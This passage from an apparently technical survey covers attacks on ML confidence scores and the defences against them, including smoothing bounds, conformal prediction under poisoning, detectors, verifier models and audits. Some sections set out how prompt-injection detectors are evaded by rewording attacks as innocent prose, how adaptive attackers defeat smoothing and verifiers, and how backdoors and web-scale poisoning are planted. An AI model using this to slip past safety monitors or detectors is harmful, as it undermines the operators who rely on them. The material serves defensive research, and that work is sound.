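| 70% | 8 | 13 |
| 80% | 19 | 28 |
| 90% | 128 | 159 |
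| 93% | 704 | 782 |

The number of labelled cases needed to detect inflated confidence grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between claimed and actual accuracy, so halving the gap about quadruples the labelling. An adversary can also set a tool's accuracy between the two levels that the operator's test is designed to distinguish. A tool that is right 89% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing a test designed to catch one that is right 80% of the time.

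The calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that the adversary cannot predict which cases the operator will label. An adversary who could predict them could leave those cases alone, and practical audits on trusted data have the same problem.

### Tampering with one case in a hundred

Detection requires many more labelled cases when an adversary tampers with only a few. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of untouched cases, the adversary tampers with 1% of all cases, and accuracy on those is 80%. Overall accuracy is then 94.85%. An operator who samples at random and looks only at overall accuracy needs about 113,000 labelled cases to detect the drop of 0.15 percentage points.

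The number of cases needed depends heavily on what the operator knows about the target. An operator who can recognise the affected kind of case, for instance because all the tampered cases concern one supplier, needs 19 of that kind, and has to draw about 1,900 cases to get them unless that kind can be sampled directly. More damage makes the tampering easier to find, but even if every tampered answer is wrong, overall accuracy falls only to 94.05%, and random sampling still takes about 3,000 cases.

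Even with 113,000 labels, operators could not prove an attack from a difference of 0.15 percentage points, because it has many innocent explanations. Madrid-García and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in models that nobody had attacked. Random sampling is a reasonable way to catch broad inflation. To catch narrow tampering, operators do better to label the answers where an adversary would gain most, such as high-stakes answers just above the gate.

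### Smoothing and its bound on confidence

Developers can also limit in advance how far an altered input can raise a score. The standard method is randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter make many copies of an input, add random noise from a normal distribution to every value in each copy, classify the copies, and take the most frequent answer. The noise scale, σ, is the standard deviation of that distribution.

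A small change to the input shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can change only by a limited amount, however the classifier labels each copy. If the leading answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that answer, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Because the true share is unknown, the software replaces p with a cautious lower estimate from the sample. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

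A vote hides how confident the classifier was. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, describe an input for which 95% of the noisy copies get the same answer, but each with a confidence barely above one half. The answer is very stable and deserves little trust. They therefore average the confidence scores of the copies instead of counting votes, and prove that the averaged score f̄ can rise only so far. For an original input x and an altered one x′ at a distance of at most R,

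$$\bar{f}(x') \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\bar{f}(x)\bigr) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose an answer has a smoothed score of 0.6 and the attacker can change the input by up to half the noise scale, so R/σ is 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, and adding 0.5 gives 0.753. The attacker can therefore raise the score to at most Φ(0.753), or about 0.77, and a gate at 0.90 would still stop the answer. An answer that starts at 0.80 could reach 0.91 and pass.

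An operator sees only the score after any attack, but can use the bound to calculate the lowest possible original score. An observed score of 0.77 means that the original was at least 0.60. Against the same attacker, the operator has to set the gate at 0.963 to be sure that every accepted answer originally scored at least 0.90. This gate also rejects some unmanipulated answers that score between 0.90 and 0.963.

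Kumar and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that uses the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies. If every copy gets 0.55, for example, the attacker has no high-scoring copies to favour. The theory covers both directions, but their experiments test only the lower bound, which protects against lost confidence.

The bound is useful only against attacks that are small compared with the noise. A shift of 0.02 in every value of a 224-by-224 picture has a Euclidean length of 7.8. For this length to be half the noise scale σ, σ would have to be about 15 times the full brightness range, and the noise would obliterate the picture. Smoothing therefore cannot usefully certify against many of the image attacks described earlier.

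The bound also limits only how much a score can change, so a smoothed score of 0.6 satisfies it even if every answer given that score is wrong.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues connect these bounds to outcomes. They first show that developers need more than stable answers, using attacks that change a ResNet50's confidence on ImageNet without changing its answers. The table gives ECE as a percentage when each pixel value can change by at most 2/255 of the brightness scale. ECE is computed over bins with equal numbers of cases.

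| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Raises confidence in the given answer | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lowers confidence in the given answer | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Lowers confidence in the true answer | 47.23 | 11.62 |

The second row shows the effect of inflated confidence alone. In the ordinary network, the attack brought ECE close to the error rate, which is the highest ECE that inflation alone can cause (24.0% for the ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv tested). In the adversarially trained network, raising the confidence scores made calibration look almost perfect, probably because that network was underconfident before the attack.

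To limit such damage, Emde and colleagues start from labelled test cases and two guarantees that smoothing provides. Within a chosen radius, the answer to each case cannot change, and its score stays between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Because the answers stay put, the attacker can only move the scores. The researchers then calculate the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, every right answer sits at its lower limit and every wrong answer at its upper limit:

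$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

If a model scores one right answer at 0.90 and one wrong answer at 0.60, an attacker limited to half the noise scale can lower the right answer's score to 0.78 and raise the wrong answer's to 0.77. The Brier score can therefore rise from 0.185 to 0.323.

The worst ECE is harder to find because an underconfident right answer cancels an overconfident wrong one in the same bin. An attacker therefore does more harm by putting them in different bins. The researchers search jointly over the scores and the bins they fall into. Their solver finds a damaging arrangement but does not prove it is the worst, so they call the result approximate.

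The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10, along with a new form of adversarial training that uses images altered to do the most harm to calibration. The table shows results, in percentages, for the most accurate models at each attack size. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's answer is right and the attacker provably cannot change it.

| Largest change (Euclidean length) | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, standard adversarial training | Worst ECE found, best calibration training |
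|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.90 | 9.97 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.83 | 27.07 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.30 | 41.32 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.36 | 47.08 |

The new training helped at the two larger sizes but made little difference at the smaller ones, and on ImageNet the researchers saw effects of only 1% to 2%. A possible error of 41 percentage points is too large to reassure anyone who relies on a gate. The figure combines lowered confidence in right answers with raised confidence in wrong ones, so it overstates the false confidence an operator faces. To measure false confidence alone, an operator could use the same limits to count the labelled wrong answers whose upper limit *u* exceeds the gate's threshold.

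The calculation leaves out every answer that smoothing cannot certify at the chosen size. Answers tend to vary across noisy copies of an uncertain input, so uncertain inputs have small certified radii. The certificate is therefore most likely to omit the answers that it is most important for a gate to stop. The certificate also requires correct labels, and it applies to new cases only if they resemble the labelled ones.

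### Conformal prediction

The guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't depend on the scores being calibrated. Developers build its sets of possible answers in four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, compute a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the tolerated rate of misses.
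4. For a new case, return every answer whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled cases and an α of 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives its top three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

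where C(X_{n+1}) is the set for the new case and Y_{n+1} is its true answer. This probability is called coverage. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. The nonconformity score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to land in any of 100 positions, and has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The model can be badly calibrated or simply bad, in which case the sets are large.

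The coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it does not justify accepting single-answer prediction sets without review, as an operator might do because they look certain. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases get single-answer sets. Coverage of 90% allows about 100 misses, and all of them could be among those 400, which would reduce accuracy on those cases to 75%.

An altered input breaks exchangeability because it no longer comes from the same source as the labelled cases. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) aimed for 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, but the prediction sets contained the true label for only about 30% of attacked images. The attack was designed to make the classifier err, so the result does not separate the effect on confidence from the effect on accuracy. Still, an operator who expected 90% coverage would overestimate it about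 threefold.

Other models can have a similar effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies language models that see wrong answers from their peers. Coverage fell most in cases that had been just above the cut-off. In cases below the cut-off, coverage rose from 13.4% to 23.6%, because the model had been confidently wrong and peer pressure moved some probability back to the right answer. An average over both groups therefore understates the harm. Calibrating each model separately did not restore 90% coverage.

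### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who makes *k* difficult labelled cases look easy can lower the cut-off by up to *k* positions in the sorted list of scores. With 1,000 labelled cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is normally the 901st score. Altering fifty cases can move it to the original 851st, which lowers coverage to 85%. Altered inputs cause a larger loss, but the lower cut-off applies to every later case, and the smaller prediction sets look like an improvement.

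If the operator knows a limit on *k*, they can compensate by moving the cut-off *k* positions the other way. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* calculates this conservative cut-off more precisely by accounting for how much the attacker can change each case. If there is no attack, the conservative cut-off makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann aim to guarantee not just average coverage but also that an attacker can neither remove an answer from any individual set nor add one to it. They divide the labelled cases into separate groups, so that a poisoned case can affect only one group, then build a set from each group and keep the answers that appear in enough of the sets. They also split the training data, train a separate classifier on each part, and combine the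 classifiers' votes.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled calibration cases in 22 groups, more than 93% of the prediction sets provably could not lose an answer when an attacker poisoned four of those cases. The share was 34% when the attacker could instead poison four training images, and 31% with three poisoned cases of each kind. Protecting against training attacks also made the sets less informative, because they contained more than three of the ten possible answers on average, compared with about one when the method protected only the calibration data.

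Poisoned training data alone does not break average coverage as long as exchangeability holds, because the cut-off adapts to whatever classifier training produces. However, Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration cases could train the classifier to do better on them than on new ones. The cut-off would then be too strict and the sets too small, so operators should keep the calibration cases secret from anyone who can influence training.

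Not all published attacks aim to produce false confidence. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first black-box poisoning attacks on conformal prediction. Scholten and Günnemann say such poisoning produces overly cautious or empty prediction sets.

### Robust prediction sets

Gendler and colleagues combine conformal prediction with smoothing to protect prediction sets against altered inputs. They average the nonconformity score over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to the average. An attacker who changes the input by at most δ can raise the resulting score by at most δ/σ, so they raise the cut-off by that amount. If the original set for the unaltered input contained the true answer, the set built for the altered input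 with the higher cut-off also contains it.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee, which assumes an exact average over all possible noise. Software can only estimate that average from a finite number of noisy copies. Putting an error margin on every estimate does not help much. If each of 10,000 labelled cases has a margin that holds with probability 0.999, the chance that they all hold is about 0.000045. Yan and colleagues instead use the estimate itself as the nonconformity score and allow for sampling error when they adjust the cut-off.

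With the repaired guarantee, the original method returned every possible answer, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Such sets always contain the correct answer but are useless. The researchers then reshaped the scores so that raising the cut-off would let in fewer extra answers. This cut the average set to 2.3 answers on CIFAR-10 and, with a tighter estimate of the sampling error, to 59 on ImageNet. The protection covers only tiny changes, since the limit of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 equals changing about 1,000 of an image's 3,072 values by one brightness level each.

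Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation the guarantee requires, and some weaken it. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) replaces separate bounds for many scores with one. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. Earlier methods guarantee that an attack cannot remove the true answer from a prediction set that contained it, but the one-sample method guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break this guarantee, so the operator has to draw the noise after the input arrives.

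Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the calibration cases before setting the cut-off. With a suitable attack strength during calibration, coverage stayed within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack strengths at test time. The operator has to anticipate roughly what the adversary will do. The method in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) and the 2025 methods also require the operator to choose a limit on the attack, and their guarantees don't cover stronger attacks.

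*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes the score from a representation of network traffic that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect. The guarantee is therefore exact, and there is no need to bound how far the score can move. This works when operators can specify which features an attacker controls. The representation may discard useful evidence, since some features an attacker can change still help distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic.

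### Whether right answers still outrank wrong ones

A confidence gate requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones, and neither calibration nor coverage ensures this. A calibrated model can give every answer the same score, and conformal sets can reach 90% coverage without separating correct top-ranked answers from incorrect ones.

Smoothing could in principle provide the missing guarantee. Suppose a right answer has a smoothed score *a* and a wrong one has *b*, and the attacker can change each input by at most R. By the bounds that Kumar and colleagues prove, the right answer stays ahead if

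$$\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b) > \frac{2R}{\sigma}$$

With R at half the noise scale, a right answer at 0.90 can fall to 0.783 and a wrong one at 0.60 can rise to 0.774, so the right answer still scores slightly higher. A wrong answer at 0.70 could rise to 0.85 and score above the right one. The share of right-wrong pairs whose order is guaranteed to hold is a lower bound on AUROC under attack. An operator could calculate this bound from labelled cases, but it would be low for an analytic whose right and wrong answers have similar scores.

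The calculation would take a lot of computation for vision-language models, whose confidence ranking an attack can reverse. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for much smaller networks, and a model that writes free text may give a different answer to each copy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that no existing certificate keeps the answer fixed and guarantees that right and wrong answers stay separable. They also tested whether their readouts met a condition sufficient to survive their attack, and none did.

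## Tests of automatic detectors and audits

An operator who cannot prove that a confidence score is safe can still look for signs of tampering. Software can examine each input for alterations or check the answer a second way, and an auditor can inspect the model and the data behind it. Researchers have tested most of these methods mainly against attacks that change the answer or lower confidence, so there is less evidence on how well they detect inflated confidence.

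### Detectors of altered images

Obadinma and colleagues tested three established detectors on images altered to attack a ResNet-50 classifier. Each detector measures properties of an image or of the network's internal representation of it. The defender trains a simple classifier on clean and attacked examples to turn these measurements into a suspicion score.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly an image gains neighbours with distance. If the number of other images within a distance r of its internal representation grows in proportion to r^d, the dimensionality is d. The detector estimates d at several layers of the network, from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest images in a batch:

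$$\mathrm{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Attacked images tend to have different values from clean ones.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the representation h lies from the typical representation of the nearest class. With μ_c for the mean of class c and Σ for the covariance matrix of the training data, it is

$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

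The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images vary little.

Spectral analysis uses a Fourier transform to break an image into ripples of different widths and measures the strength of each. Attacks often add fine ripples that ordinary photographs lack.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-100. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

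| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis distance | Spectral analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, changes the answer | 0.901 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Black-box, raises confidence | 0.639 | 0.781 | 0.523 |
| Black-box, lowers confidence | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| White-box, changes the answer | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| White-box, raises confidence | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| White-box, lowers confidence | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.749 |

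On one image collection, the spectral detector recognised every ordinary black-box attack but did little better than chance on black-box overconfidence attacks, which only raise confidence. It did no better against these on the other two collections, with AUROCs of 0.518 and 0.504, but it caught white-box overconfidence attacks on all three.

The attacks' settings suggest a reason. The ordinary black-box attack starts by adding faint stripes across the whole image, which leave a strong mark in the spectrum. Obadinma and colleagues left out that step because it tends to change the model's answer. Their attack also stops once confidence exceeds 0.99, and half of the CIFAR-100 images needed no more than one query, so it probably altered many of them very little or not at all. The white-box attack, by contrast, computes a change for every pixel value at each of ten steps. The overconfidence version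 applies about 80% of those changes and the underconfidence version only about 5%, which would also explain why the detectors caught the overconfidence version more easily.

The spectral detector must also have missed many altered images, because unaltered images cannot explain the whole result. If the attack left a share *u* of the images unaltered and the detector recognised all the others, AUROC would be 1 − *u*/2. An AUROC of 0.523 would then require about 95% of the images to be unaltered. But the attack raised mean confidence by 0.08, and altering the other 5% could have raised it by only about 0.05, even if confidence on each of those images went from 0 to 1.

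The attack that escaped detection also raised the network's mean confidence more than the white-box attack did.

Even the better detectors would be hard to use where attacks are rare, because false alarms could far outnumber genuine ones. In the white-box test on CIFAR-100, the spectral detector classified 90% of images correctly. If it were equally accurate on clean and attacked images, and an adversary altered one image in 1,000, only about one alarm in 112 would be genuine.

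### Consistency under small changes

Another check alters the image slightly and compares the new answer with the old one. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) altered each image in six ways, one at a time: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, noise and compression. They recorded *S*, the share of changes that left the answer the same, and *D*, the average change in the confidence score. Their consistency score is (*S* + 1 − *D*)/2.

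On clean images, this score predicted errors less well than the ordinary confidence score in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among the high-confidence answers that a confidence gate accepts, *S* alone predicted errors at close to chance level. Models for retinal scans gave many wrong answers that stayed the same under the small changes.

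Under white-box attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images better than the confidence score did, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37. A value that far below 0.5 suggests that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence scores than the clean ones, so a gate that accepted only high-confidence images would have tended to favor the attacked ones.

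Attacks of this type normally change the answer. An answer-preserving overconfidence attack may be harder to catch, because of an inequality that Kalita and Singh prove. A small change to the image can alter the answer only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

Here γ is the margin between the two highest logits, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of the shift the change causes in the logits. An overconfidence attack widens the margin. With two options, raising confidence from 0.60 to 0.97 widens it from 0.41 to 3.48. Blurring that shifts the logits by a length of 1 could alter the answer before the attack but not after it, so the attack would make a wrong answer look more stable.

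The confidence score may still reveal the attack if the small changes undo it. Suppose an unattacked answer has a confidence of 0.60, the small changes move it by 0.03 on average, and four of the six leave the answer the same. The consistency score is then 0.82. Now suppose an attack raises the confidence to 0.97. If the small changes undo the attack completely, confidence moves by about 0.37 and the consistency score falls to 0.65. If they undo little of it, so that confidence moves by 0.10 and the answer never changes, the consistency score rises to 0.95. A defender should therefore look at *D* separately, and needs to know how much of an attack usually survives the small changes.

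### Re-encoding, smoothing and adaptive attackers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues developed an attack on vision-language models that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. They applied five operations that take little computation to the pictures and measured how much of the attack's effect on a probe's score remained. They also recorded how often the operation itself changed the model's answer. The table gives medians, with ranges in brackets.

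| Operation | Attack's effect that remained | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 48% (38–76%) | 17% (3–36%) |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 68% (49–90%) | 16% (2–38%) |
| Blurring | 71% (53–97%) | 11% (2–17%) |
| Resizing and cropping | 78% (60–105%) | 8% (2–14%) |
| Reducing colour depth to 4 bits | 96% (72–103%) | 13% (4–27%) |

Strong JPEG compression roughly halved the attack's effect, but it also changed about one answer in six. Values above 100% mean the operation increased the attack's effect. The attacker in these tests had not prepared for the operations, so the figures are a best case for the defender.

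The researchers tested smoothing, which averages a probe's score over noisy copies of the picture, against both an attacker who ignored it and an adaptive attacker, who knew about it. The adaptive attacker optimised the picture against the average over noisy copies. These are the AUROCs at the higher of two noise levels:

| Model and benchmark | No attack | Attack that ignores smoothing | Adaptive attack |
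|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL, GQA | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

Anyone who had tested only the first attack would have concluded that smoothing solves the problem. In general, a test against an attacker who does not know the defence shows the best the defence can do, and the defender still has to test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The black-box overconfidence attack escaped the spectral detector even though nobody had designed it to.

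A defence that an adaptive attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it makes the attack less effective. Kalita and Singh found that an attacker could evade their consistency check by penalising instability, but that the attack then succeeded much less often.

### A second model as a check

An alteration that works on one model often works less well on another, so operators can compare models or average their outputs. Obadinma and colleagues prepared images that lowered a vision transformer's confidence and gave the same images to a ResNet. They chose to lower confidence rather than raise it because an accurate network's confidence has little room to rise.

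The black-box attack lowered the transformer's mean confidence by 0.48 and the ResNet's by only 0.14, a gap that comparing the two models would reveal. The white-box attack lowered them by 0.21 and 0.19, a gap that would be much harder to notice.

Averaging the two networks' outputs did not remove the effect. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 under the black-box attack and to 0.637 under the white-box attack. Calibration error remained low in the white-box case, which implies that the ensemble's accuracy also fell to about 64%. The attack preserved the transformer's answers but changed some of the ensemble's, so a change in the combined answer can be another warning sign. These results do not measure how well an ensemble detects inflated confidence.

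A separate verifier model is more independent. It receives the question, the picture and the first model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairings of an answering model with a verifier, giving the attacker increasing access to the verifier. The attacker always knew which answers were right. In the white-box test, it could use only pictures that left the first model's answer unchanged.

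| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC, all 12 pairs | Mean AUROC, 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees only whether it accepts an answer | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees its confidence score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| White-box | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The nine pairs exclude Molmo as verifier because the researchers could only approximate its image processing when they computed gradients. That made the white-box attack on it weaker than it should have been.

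With no access to the verifier, the attacker had to rely on pictures prepared against the answering model. On those pictures, the verifier did far better than the answering model's own confidence signal, which had an AUROC of about 0.05. Compared with having no access, the attacker gained no clear advantage from seeing the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions, but did gain one from seeing its confidence score, and 600 queries were enough to push the verifier's average AUROC below chance. Operators should therefore keep a verifier's scores private, in line with Kegelmeyer's advice.

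The verifier's decisions were hardest to flip when its initial confidence was highest. In the pair with the strongest verifier, the cases that a query-only attacker could not flip started an average of 0.335 from the decision threshold, compared with 0.047 for those that flipped. Weak verifiers have few such high-confidence cases. Before any attack, two of the 12 were no better than chance, and the average was 0.655, below the 0.72 to 0.83 that signals inside the answering models typically achieved on clean pictures. Operators who rely on a verifier alone gain independence but lose some everyday usefulness.

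The white-box test attacked only the verifier. Requiring both signals to be high instead would make an attack harder, because a single picture would have to inflate both.

### Prompt-injection detectors that are confidently wrong

Text inputs need different detectors. Operators often place a small model in front of a language model to screen documents and web pages for prompt injection. The detector returns a probability of attack, and the system lets through any input that scores below a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* examines what happens when the detector is overconfident.

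The study covers ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. For each detector, the researcher set a threshold that raised an alarm on about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection. He kept that threshold for other kinds of text, including instructions hidden in emails and tables, as an operator might when new types of attack appear. He then measured the severity of the misses:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i)$$

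Here M is the set of attacks the detector missed, and p_i is the probability of attack it assigned to case i. A severity of 1 means the detector assigned every missed attack a probability of 0.

Detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. But severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00, meaning almost none of the missed attacks were borderline. A second threshold that sends borderline cases to a person would therefore not help much.

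An ordinary calibration audit can miss this, as the earlier example of Prompt-Guard-2 showed. That test used 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up about 7% of the cases. The ECE on the attacks was 0.907, and 7% of that is about 0.065, enough to account for the whole overall ECE of 0.062. With ten times as many harmless documents, the attacks would contribute less than 0.01, although the detector would be just as wrong about every attack.

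All three detectors had trouble with hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour without using harmful language, such as an order to reply in code or in another language. The researcher asked two open language models to summarise the documents. The detectors had classified most of the attacks that worked on those models as safe, with near-certainty.

A controlled experiment presented harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, each on its own and inside a document. The detectors responded to harmful wording but hardly to the presence of a hidden instruction, which suggests why they miss attacks. An attacker with no access to a detector's internals could exploit this by having a program rewrite the attacks as innocent prose. This raised the miss rate to nearly 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked on the target models. A general language model used as the judge also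 missed this kind of attack.

Such detectors would probably be even less useful against the false comments that Li and colleagues planted on web pages, because those comments contain no instructions to detect.

### Auditing a hidden model with Confidential Guardian

The checks described so far examine individual inputs. Suppliers can also tamper with the model itself, and they often keep its parameters secret, which makes the model hard for a customer or regulator to audit. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

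Their concern is a provider that uses false uncertainty to discriminate. A lender might have a policy of declining applicants when its model is unsure. The researchers' attack, Mirage, trains the model to be unsure about a chosen group while still giving the right answers. Outside the group, training proceeds normally. Inside it, training pulls the model's probabilities toward a target that gives the right answer only a slight lead. With C possible answers and a small number ε, the target is

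$$t(\text{right answer}) = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad t(\text{any other answer}) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

With two possible answers and an ε of 0.1, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the right answer and 0.45 to the wrong one. The model remains accurate, but a system that requires high confidence rejects the whole group.

The audit works as follows:

1. The provider makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters. The commitment keeps them secret but prevents the provider from changing them later without detection.
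2. The auditor supplies a trusted reference set of labelled cases.
3. The provider runs the model on those cases and sorts the answers into bins by confidence.
4. The provider proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit, and that the scores came from the committed model. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the parameters.
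5. When a customer later submits a case, the provider proves that the answer and its confidence score came from the same committed model.

The last step stops a provider from showing the auditor one model and using another on customers. It also prevents anyone from changing the model's score before it reaches the customer, provided the customer checks the proof. Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model.

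Mirage lowers confidence, so the calibration check's success against it is not direct evidence that the check detects inflated confidence. It should also detect inflation, because calibration error ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but inflation is easier to hide. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,600 of 2,000 reference cases a confidence of 0.98 and 40 a confidence of 0.55. The table shows the effect on the bin that receives the tampered cases.

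| Tampering | Cases in the bin | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in the bin | Overall ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers 50 right answers from 0.98 to 0.55 | 90 | 80.0% | 0.55 | 0.250 | 0.012 |
| Raises 50 answers, 30 of them right, from 0.60 to 0.98 | 1,650 | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Lowered scores stand out because few honest cases have a confidence near 0.55. Inflated scores are harder to spot because many honest scores are also high. Overall expected calibration error (ECE) is about the same for both kinds of manipulation, and low enough to pass many audits. An auditor concerned about false confidence should therefore calculate the signed gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each group that an adversary might target.

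The audit can detect tampering only if the reference set contains enough cases from the affected group. If it contains none, the provider can truthfully prove that the model is well calibrated on the reference set, and the proof will make the tampered model more credible. A random set of 2,000 cases has a 14% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. On average, it would include two cases from that group, but exposing even a large calibration gap takes around twenty.

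The same limit applies to backdoors, since a reference set will not contain a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor so that no feasible amount of querying would find any input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

The audit can fail if the provider sees the reference cases before making the commitment, because the provider can then train the model to be well calibrated on them. The method also cannot detect altered inputs. A model that has not been tampered with can give an inflated score to an altered picture, and the proof would correctly confirm that the score came from that model.

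### Signed models and data provenance

Signatures let customers check that a model file has not changed since its release. The developer computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. In *Taming the Wild West of ML* (2025), Google announced the first stable version of a software library for signing models, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The library can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an identity and records it in a public log.

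A signature would reveal the kind of editing that made a face-recognition network misidentify Morgan Freeman, if it happened after the developer had signed the file. It wouldn't reveal a change that the developer, or an insider with access to the signing process, had planted before signing. The signature would still be valid, though it would show who was responsible for the file.

Provenance records document where each data item came from and who changed it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows why these records matter. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses from which developers download the pictures. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its pictures. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a widely used collection.

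Publishing a hash of every picture with the list would expose such replacements, but checking the hashes would also reject pictures that have changed innocently, for example because a website resized them. A matching hash also doesn't show that a picture was harmless or correctly labelled when someone first recorded it.

*AI Data Security* (US National Security Agency and partner agencies, 2025) recommends tracking the provenance of training data and using digital signatures to authenticate changes to it. These measures would expose someone who secretly flipped labels in a finished data set, but they would not expose a registered contributor who supplied false labels from the start or used clean-label poisoning.

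Provenance records, which show who supplied what data, are still useful after a warning. A defender can use them to retrain the analytic without one contributor's data and see whether its confidence on trusted cases changes, or to run outlier measures such as Sandia's on that contributor's data alone. Without them, the defender would have to search the whole data set.

### What each method needs and misses

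| Method | What the defender needs | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors of altered images | Clean and attacked examples, and for two of the three detectors, access to the network's internals | Attacks that change the answer, and white-box overconfidence attacks | Misses many black-box overconfidence attacks, and raises many false alarms when attacks are rare |
| Consistency under small changes | Several extra runs for each input | Fragile alterations | Inflated confidence can make a wrong answer more stable |
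| Re-encoding | Control of the input before it reaches the model | Weakens alterations and may reveal a drop in the score | Leaves about half of the effect or more, and changes some answers |
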